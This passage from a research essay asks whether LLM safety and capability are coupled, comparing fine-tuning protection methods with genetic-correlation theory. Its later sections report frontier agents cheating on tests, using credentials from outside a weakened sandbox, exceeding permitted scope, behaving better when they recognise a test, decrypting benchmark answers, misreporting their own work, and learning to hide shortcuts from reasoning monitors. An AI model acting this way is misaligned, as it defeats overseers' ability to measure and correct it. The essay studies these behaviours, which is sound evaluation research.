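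GuardSpace did less well when a rival team retested it. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the group that had scored weights by their expected safety impact, tested it in *ASCENT* on four newer models, with a LoRA rank of 32 instead of 128. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests succeeded 24.0 per cent of the time before fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the rate was 24.5 per cent with GuardSpace and 29.0 per cent without protection. After training on news classification, it was 37.0 per cent with GuardSpace and 39.0 per cent without, so the projector hardly helped. The test prompts differed from those of Zhang and colleagues, and the lower rank may have affected the results, but a projector that works for one task may not work as well for another.

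### Why freezing the right weights may not be enough

Kim and colleagues argue that protecting the most important weights is not enough, because fine-tuning can still weaken refusal by changing the others. Their weight-space reparameterisation method of October 2026 addresses this by rotating each weight matrix before freezing part of it.

Their most useful comparison tests freezing in both the original and the rotated coordinates. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on school mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 20.8 per cent of the time and mathematics accuracy was 41.2 per cent. Freezing the most important original weights reduced jailbreak success to 9.2 per cent, with accuracy at 40.4 per cent. Freezing the most important rotated coefficients reduced it to 6.9 per cent, with accuracy at 39.0 per cent. Most of the improvement in safety therefore came from freezing, while the rotation added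 a smaller gain and lowered accuracy somewhat.

The case against protecting identified parts is stronger in Llama-3.1-8B. After fine-tuning with an earlier method that freezes safety neurons, jailbreaks succeeded 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 5.6 per cent with the rotation method. But each method used its own learning rate, so the choice of neurons may not explain the whole difference.

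Kim and colleagues calculate the new coordinates once and keep them fixed for three passes through the data. Their results show that a better choice of directions helps and can keep helping for a run of that length. They did not test whether updating the coordinates would help more.

### Updating the protected directions

The curved valley shows why a projection might need updating. When refusal depends on w₂ − ½w₁², freezing w₂ at zero is harmless at first. But when w₁ reaches 1, the safe value of w₂ is 0.5, and the safety loss is 0.125. A developer who recalculates the safe direction after every rise of 0.1 in w₁ ends with w₂ at 0.45 and a loss of about 0.001. Some error remains because each straight step slightly misses the curve, and these misses add up unless corrected.

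Qi and colleagues measured how quickly the sensitive directions change in real models. For each weight matrix, they calculated the gradient of a safety score, kept its strongest patterns, and repeated the calculation later in training. The average cosine between the old and new patterns declined gradually but was still above 0.8 after 16 steps for all four models and all four tasks. A fixed estimate therefore stays useful for a while but becomes less reliable as training continues.

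Their method, ASCENT, recalculates the patterns every 16 steps. It weakens only the parts of each task update that would reduce safety, and at each recalculation it makes a small update that raises safety. The table shows the effect of the recalculation interval after training on school mathematics, averaged over the four models.

| Steps between recalculations | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Harmful requests that succeed (%) |
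|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.2 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 90.9 | 5.8 |
| 16 | 92.0 | 7.3 |
| 24 | 92.1 | 11.7 |

A shorter interval keeps the estimate more current but also adds safety training, so the table does not isolate the benefit of updating the estimate. In another comparison, the full method reduced the attack success rate by an average of 24.4 percentage points relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Without periodic recalculation, the reduction was 20.2 points, so a single estimate produced most of the improvement.

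The ASCENT results also cast doubt on an assumption behind the fourth-power law. Springer and colleagues start from a model whose safety no small change could improve, but Qi and colleagues made every model safer than it was before fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 24.0 to 2.5 per cent during training on news classification. If safety has a slope at the start, a conflicting task can reduce it in direct proportion to t, which is faster at first than t² or t⁴.

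Guo and colleagues studied a longer sequence, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn, with about 5,000 examples of each. Their method estimates the sensitive directions from a Fisher matrix, removes most of each task gradient's component along them, and updates the estimate after every subject. It also penalises changes to the model's answers on safety data, and adds a short round of safety training if refusals fall too far. The safety score combines refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias.

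| Training so far | Ordinary LoRA | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| + law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| + code | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| + finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| + science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

Without the updates, the score after three subjects was 80.1 instead of 85.2. The original estimate also gave most of the benefit here. Updating it cut the remaining drop in score by nearly half, but the score still fell by about 2 points with each subject. Under ordinary LoRA, the decline was closer to a straight line than to a fourth power. However, this score is not the log-probability loss used in the theory, and each subject was a new task.

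Updating the protection seems to help more when it depends on the slopes of the loss, as in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, than when it blocks inputs, as in GuardSpace. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a further reason for optimism. It reports that fine-tuning Llama-3 8B changed the shape of the model's loss on harmful content by only 1.46 per cent, compared with 20.37 per cent for general data. This is compatible with the changing patterns in ASCENT, because training moves the model's weights to points where the slope can differ, even if the overall shape of the loss stays the same.

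A developer who controls the training can therefore slow the loss of safety considerably by using an updated projection, and can correct much of the remaining loss with occasional safety training.

### Lines of least resistance

Biologists have also asked how long the G-matrix continues to affect the direction of evolution. In 1996 Schluter proposed, from work on stickleback fish, that populations adapting to new conditions tend to evolve close to the direction with the most genetic variance, even when another direction would improve fitness faster. He called this direction the genetic line of least resistance. In the earlier example of two traits with a correlation of 0.6, that line is an equal rise in both. Selection on trait one alone points 45 degrees away from the line, but the population's response is only 14 degrees away.

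Costa e Silva, Potts and Harrison (2020), in *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance*, looked for this bias in the eucalyptus tree *Eucalyptus globulus*. They used data on four wood traits, including density and lignin content, from 1,857 trees from 10 populations grown in one field trial. The G-matrices of the mainland and island populations were similar, and one axis accounted for 84 per cent of the genetic variance in the combined matrix. The main direction in which the populations had diverged was only 5.9 degrees from that axis (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 11.8 degrees).

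Schluter's idea predicts this, but it does not prove that genetic variance steered the trees' evolution. Costa e Silva and colleagues point out that long-term selection could have shaped both the G-matrix and the differences between populations. Evidence from fly wings is ambiguous in the same way. *How does the strength of selection influence genetic correlations?* (Chantepie and Chevin, 2020) describes work by Houle and colleagues in which differences between *Drosophila* species lined up with both the genetic variation within species and the effects of new mutations. Bolstad and colleagues showed that genetic correlations among the same wing traits can change when experimenters select for particular combinations, so selection can move the lines of least resistance, although they may last for a long time.

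Chantepie and Chevin calculated where a genetic correlation should settle. New mutations push it towards the correlation between their own effects on the two traits, ρₘ, and selection for certain combinations pushes it towards another value, ρₛ. In a large population, if the two traits have equal mutational variance and are under equally strong selection, the result is

ρ = (ρₛ√(1 − ρₘ²) + ρₘ√(1 − ρₛ²)) / (√(1 − ρₘ²) + √(1 − ρₛ²))

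If mutations have a correlation of 0.8 and selection favours no correlation between the traits, the genetic correlation settles at 0.5. A trait's autonomy is then 0.75, compared with 0.36 if mutation alone set the correlation. Stronger selection on both traits doesn't change these figures. In a small population, genetic drift (random change from one generation to the next) weakens the effect of selection, so weak selection leaves the genetic correlation close to that of the mutations.

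Lines of least resistance correspond to direct overlap in a network, because a constant G-matrix biases evolution from the first generation. The turning gradient is more like a G-matrix that changes over the generations. Biologists expect the bias towards the line of least resistance to fade as selection continues, while Springer and colleagues expect interference to grow. One likely reason for this difference is that selection keeps acting on every trait that affects survival, but ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics doesn't reward the model for refusing harmful requests. The small safety updates in ASCENT and the safety training in SafeAnchor restore some of the selection for safety, much as Marchini and colleagues selected against heavier mice in every generation.

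### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would start with tasks whose first gradients have almost no component in the sensitive subspace. Researchers would estimate the curvature term for each task before training. This may take less computation than Springer and colleagues suggest, because the theorem needs only the product Hg, not the whole table H. Researchers could approximate Hg by calculating the gradient, taking a tiny step along it, and calculating the gradient again. They would need enough data to keep noise from hiding the difference between the two gradients.

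Researchers would then train copies of several models for thousands of steps, recording the log-probability loss on new safety examples at short intervals. Refusal rates alone would not be enough, because the loss may rise for some time before the model changes its answers. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a loss that grows as t² has a slope of 2, and one that grows as t⁴ has a slope of 4. If curvature is responsible, training on tasks with a larger curvature term should also reduce safety more.

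The copies would need different kinds of protection: none, a fixed projection at every step, a projection updated every 16 steps, and a random projection of the same size. None would receive the extra safety training that ASCENT and SafeAnchor combine with their updates. If the fixed projection kept safety constant, the turning gradient would be a problem only for unprotected training. If safety declined under the fixed projection but not under the updated one, the sensitive directions must have moved. A decline under both would mean that the estimated subspace missed part of what safety depends on, or that the steps were too large for the correction to work. A further set of copies, with safety training but no projection, would show whether the projection is needed.

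Finally, the researchers would remove the protection and train every copy on the same ordinary data. If the protected copies then lost their safety as fast as the others, the separation would have existed only in the training procedure, not in the weights.

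## What the measurements of safety and capability can show

Most of the evidence on separate tuning is test scores, and two scores can rise or fall together even if the weights do not connect the behaviours they measure. Researchers cite correlations between scores across many models, changes in both scores while one model trains, and overlap between gradients. Only the last directly measures coupling in the weights.

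### Observed and inherited correlations

Geneticists call the correlation they observe among animals the phenotypic correlation. It combines inherited differences with differences in food, weather and luck, and can have the opposite sign from the genetic correlation.

Suppose the size and number of hens' eggs each have a variance of 1, half of it genetic. Genes that enlarge the eggs reduce their number, which gives a genetic covariance of −0.2. But well-fed hens lay more and larger eggs, which adds a covariance of 0.4. The phenotypic correlation is therefore −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2, while the genetic correlation is −0.2/0.5 = −0.4. Selecting for larger eggs would reduce the number of eggs, although a breeder who relied on the hens' records would expect it to increase.

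A developer's budget can have the same effect as food. Suppose each unit of pretraining raises a model's capability score by 10 points, and each unit of safety training raises its safety score by 10 but lowers its capability score by 2. If a small developer pays for 4 units of pretraining and 1 of safety training, its model scores 38 for capability and 10 for safety. A medium-sized developer's model, with 6 and 3 units, scores 54 and 30, and a large developer's, with 9 and 6, scores 78 and 60. Among these three models, the more capable ones are also safer, even though safety training made each of them less capable.

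Following a single model through training removes differences between developers, but the training data can still change two behaviours together even if they are unrelated in the weights. If the gradients for honesty and mathematics are at right angles and the data reward both, both scores will rise.

| Evidence | Nearest equivalent in genetics | Main weakness as evidence of coupling |
|---|---|---|
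| Two scores correlate across models | Phenotypic correlation | Developers differ in budget, data and safety training |
| Two scores change together in one model | Response to selection | The data may reward both behaviours, or change the format of every answer |
| Two gradients overlap | Genetic covariance | The result holds only near the present weights |

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

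*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. It compares the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, ranging from common-sense questions to competition mathematics. Ren and colleagues rescaled each test to the same mean and variance, then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, using the same kind of calculation that finds the main composite trait in a G-matrix. This capability score accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the test scores. It was 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest open models at the time, and −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion weights.

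Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The table gives some of the results.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
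| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Getting hazardous biology questions wrong | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was 0.68.

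Several of these correlations follow from what the benchmarks contain. QuALITY and GPQA count as safety benchmarks because researchers use them to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but their questions test reading and science. The correlation for WMDP has the opposite sign only because wrong answers raise the score. These results are not evidence that a separate safety behaviour shares weights with a skill, since all three benchmarks measure the skill itself.

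The formula for a safety score can also make it correlate with capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 90 per cent confident and is right 90 per cent of the time, while another is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, because it combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and calibration when they measured calibration with the Brier score, and 0.20 when they used calibration error alone.

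Benchmarks of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, seem generally to track capability, while benchmarks of conduct, such as the sycophancy test, may not. This distinction is not reliable enough to replace measuring the correlation. Even for conduct, a correlation across models is a poor guide to what training can do. In the experiment by Mou and colleagues, the rank correlation between resistance to jailbreaks and mathematics across the three original models was 0.5. After a short run of LoRA safety training, which changed each mathematics score by less than 3 points, it was −0.5. The sign reversed because Mistral, the weakest at mathematics, narrowly overtook Qwen in safety. A small change can therefore reverse such a correlation, though three models are far too few to estimate a general one.

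Ren and colleagues wanted to find out whether a benchmark measures anything that a capability test doesn't, and comparing many models makes sense for that. They were sceptical of relying on researchers to hold the model constant, because researchers often ignore such norms. But measuring coupling requires holding the model constant. The models they tested are much weaker than current ones, so the correlations they found may have changed.

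### Comparing fine-tuned models at a known capability

Experiments on one model at a time have their own problems. The experiments on SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, two widely cited ways to preserve safety during fine-tuning, differed in the layers trained, the settings, and the harmful questions and judges used to test the results. A method may also seem safe only because it prevents the model from learning much. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) therefore proposes choosing the settings as a company would, by accuracy on the task the model is supposed to learn.

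Researchers fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on Alpaca and on four tasks with checkable answers. They used four LoRA settings and made five passes through the data, testing the models on 1,840 unsafe prompts after each pass. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and fell later, while accuracy kept rising. A researcher who stopped after one pass could therefore report a loss of safety that a company training to full accuracy would not see.

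The largest apparent losses of safety came from tasks with very short answers. Training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, teaches a model to reply with a single letter. The effect on safety was measured with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It rated 27.0 per cent of the 4-billion-weight Qwen model's answers harmful before this training and 48.7 per cent after. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read such answers and found that many were single characters. Llama Guard often labelled these unsafe, even though a reply of "B" gives no help to someone asking for a bank robbery plan. The score therefore counted a loss of conversational ability as a loss of safety.

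The opposite mistake also occurs. For example, Mou and colleagues used a knowledge test that counted refusals of harmless questions as wrong answers. Either kind of scoring error makes two behaviours look more tightly coupled than they are.

A model's measured safety depends on the judge and the questions, even when its answers make sense. After training on Alpaca, the 1-billion-weight Llama model often became less harmful according to Llama Guard but complied with more requests according to a second judge. After training on school mathematics, the 8-billion-weight Llama model was safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

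Vishnubhotla and colleagues then tested SafeLoRA, which, like the filter Ponkshe and colleagues studied, takes its directions from the difference between an aligned model and its base model. After LoRA training, it projects the update onto those directions wherever the update differs too much from its projection. The table compares the most accurate version of each model with and without SafeLoRA.

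| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA (%) | Accuracy, SafeLoRA (%) | Harmful answers, LoRA (%) | Harmful answers, SafeLoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, mathematics | 35.8 | 32.7 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 68.5 | 67.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 4B, mathematics | 72.8 | 79.1 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 8B, mathematics | 76.8 | 81.6 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama 1B, science | 55.4 | 47.4 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
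| Llama 8B, science | 74.1 | 69.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 4B, science | 75.3 | 76.8 | 14.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 8B, science | 77.7 | 75.9 | 5.7 | 9.7 |

In mathematics, the Llama models became safer but somewhat less accurate, whereas the Qwen models improved in both respects. Whether a study found a trade-off would therefore depend on which family it tested. The science results are less consistent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say that SafeLoRA makes the Llama models safer but less capable, yet the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Llama 8B was both less safe and less accurate than ordinary LoRA. Even the safest version, with 3.3 per cent harmful answers, was barely safer than ordinary LoRA and 6 points less accurate.

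These comparisons do not quite match capability, because even the most accurate versions under each method differ in accuracy by up to 8 points. The published variation is also across LoRA settings rather than repeated runs. Cao and colleagues found that changing only the random seed typically moved harmful compliance by 5 points, which is more than most of the harmfulness differences in the table.

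### Cheating rates in frontier models

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that highly capable models also differ in how often they cheat. Its unfinished benchmark tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the lowest rate, cheating in about 10 per cent of runs on average, mostly in two of the test environments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the next lowest rate, about three times as high.

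Anthropic designed Fable 5.2 for its hardest technical tasks, so its results show that a highly skilled model need not cheat often, at least in tests like these. But they cannot show whether safety training made Fable 5.2 less skilled. Measuring that loss, known as an alignment tax, requires comparing the same model with and without its safety training, whereas this benchmark compares models that may differ in size, data and training.

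Successive versions of one model are easier to compare. Anthropic deliberately weakens a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model, and tests whether the model uses credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Capability rose at the same time. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known security flaws in one test, compared with 81.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, the previous version in the line, on tasks with checkable answers.

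A developer can evidently release a version that scores better on both safety and capability. Comparing the versions does not isolate the effect of shared weights, because they may differ in pretraining, safety data and rewards. The gain in skill might have helped reduce the violations, made them harder to reduce, or had no effect. Opus 5.5 was less successful at finding the flaws, but its violation rate of 3.3 per cent was nearly the same as that of Mythos 5.2.

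Some safety differences between products come from outside the main model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Separate classifiers block risky requests to Fable, and an older model answers instead. A test of the whole product could therefore find Fable much safer than Mythos, even though the underlying model has the same weights in both.

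One safety score also does not predict another. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it rated the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low, based on an automated assessment. Yet the same model had the 39 per cent rate in the sandbox test, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes nine of 43 outside test runs in which it took actions beyond the permitted scope. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about one kind of weapon and worse in those about surveillance. Of the models in its agent tests, Opus 5.5 also helped most often with legitimate security work and refused malicious requests least often. Coupling between usefulness and compliance could produce this pattern, but so could a change in how the developer rewarded helpfulness.

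### When a model recognises the test

A low rate of bad behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave similarly elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post adds that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

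A model with a low violation rate in a sandbox could still break the rules often when it does not recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of test scenarios as tests and never breaks the rules in those. If its overall violation rate is 3.1 per cent, it must break the rules in 62 per cent of the rest, since 0.05 × 0.62 = 0.031. This example is extreme and invented, but we cannot rule it out from the sandbox score alone.

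A small experiment by peralice gives a more moderate picture. It tested two models on a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, and half of the comparison included one added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Shortcuts without the line (%) | Shortcuts with the line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57 | 53 |
| Fable 5.2 | 34 | 7 |

With a line announcing the test, the newer model, Fable 5.2, took the shortcut 46 percentage points less often than the older one. Without the line, the difference was 23 points, so half of the apparent improvement under an announced test came from a stronger reaction to the announcement. The other half may be a real change in conduct, although Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test even without the line. The results come from a single task, and the author calls them very tentative.

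Recognising a test is a skill, so more capable models may do it more often. If they also behave better when they recognise a test, their safety scores will rise with capability even if their conduct outside tests stays the same. A researcher could wrongly conclude that capability and good character improve together.

### Misconduct that raises a capability score

Test awareness can also distort capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised that it was being tested on web searching and decrypted the answers. These answers raise the capability score, although the model has not done the searching that the test is meant to measure.

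Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly and gets credit for another 20 by cheating. If safety training stops the cheating and changes nothing else, the capability score falls from 80 to 60. A researcher who didn't inspect the answers would report an alignment tax of 20 points, even though the model had lost no skill.

Inspecting test records catches some cheating but misses some. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in the records of its tests, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards institute, has people check each case its tool detects, which removes false alarms but doesn't find cheating the tool missed. It presents its figures as counts of what the tool found rather than as claims about any model's behaviour.

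Training can make the problem worse if it rewards a model for how its reasoning looks to a monitor. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 40 of 100 tasks and admits to 30 of them in its written reasoning. If training penalises the admissions, the model may learn to admit to only 10 while still taking all 40. A monitor that searches the reasoning for admissions would then record a large gain in safety, although the model's behaviour had not changed.

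Such a penalty can change whether a model mentions a shortcut without changing whether it takes one. Any safety score based on a model's own account of its conduct can fail in the same way. When peralice skimmed runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's account of its work made them look like false alarms, but the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. If such a safety score improves while the capability score stays constant, the developer may seem to have tuned safety separately but may only have changed what the model discloses.

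### A better test

A test of whether safety and capability are coupled should start with copies of one model, so that budget, pretraining and architecture are the same. Some copies would train on safety data, and others on the same amount of harmless data with answers of similar length and format. Matching the answers would keep effects of format, such as the effect of DirectRefusal's short, fixed reasoning, out of the comparison.

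The researchers would save each copy at many points during training and compare safety at equal capability and capability at equal safety. Comparing only the final copies would not be enough, because two methods may have stopped at different points on the same curve of safety against capability. Comparing whole curves would show whether one method achieves more safety at every level of capability. The capability tests should include persuasion, which Young expects to keep overlapping with harmful conduct. The scoring should separate wrong answers from refusals and give no credit for cheating.

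Safety also needs several measures, covering harmful compliance, honesty, cheating and the refusal of harmless requests. At least two judges should score the answers and put incoherent ones in a separate category. For agents, researchers should examine actions and files rather than the model's description of them. They should run each scenario with and without a statement that it is a test. The difference would give a minimum estimate of how much the model's behaviour depends on being observed, but it would not show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing.

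Detecting small effects requires repeated runs. If the typical 5-point variation that Cao and colleagues found is the gap between the highest and lowest of three runs, the standard deviation is about 3 points. Two averages would then have to differ by more than roughly 5 points to stand out from chance with three runs of each kind, or by about 2.7 points with ten runs of each kind.

To connect the scores with the weights, the researchers would calculate the gradient for each safety trait and each skill before training, and use the inner products to predict which scores should change together. They would then keep the data and scoring the same and vary only which weight changes they allow: all of them, a LoRA addition, or updates projected away from the capability gradients. If the capability loss at a given level of safety still differs, the data and scoring cannot be the reason. The comparison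 of LoRA with full fine-tuning by Mou and colleagues came close to this design, but LoRA left Qwen less safe than full fine-tuning did. Part of LoRA's advantage in mathematics could therefore have come from its smaller gain in safety, and only a comparison at equal safety would show how much.
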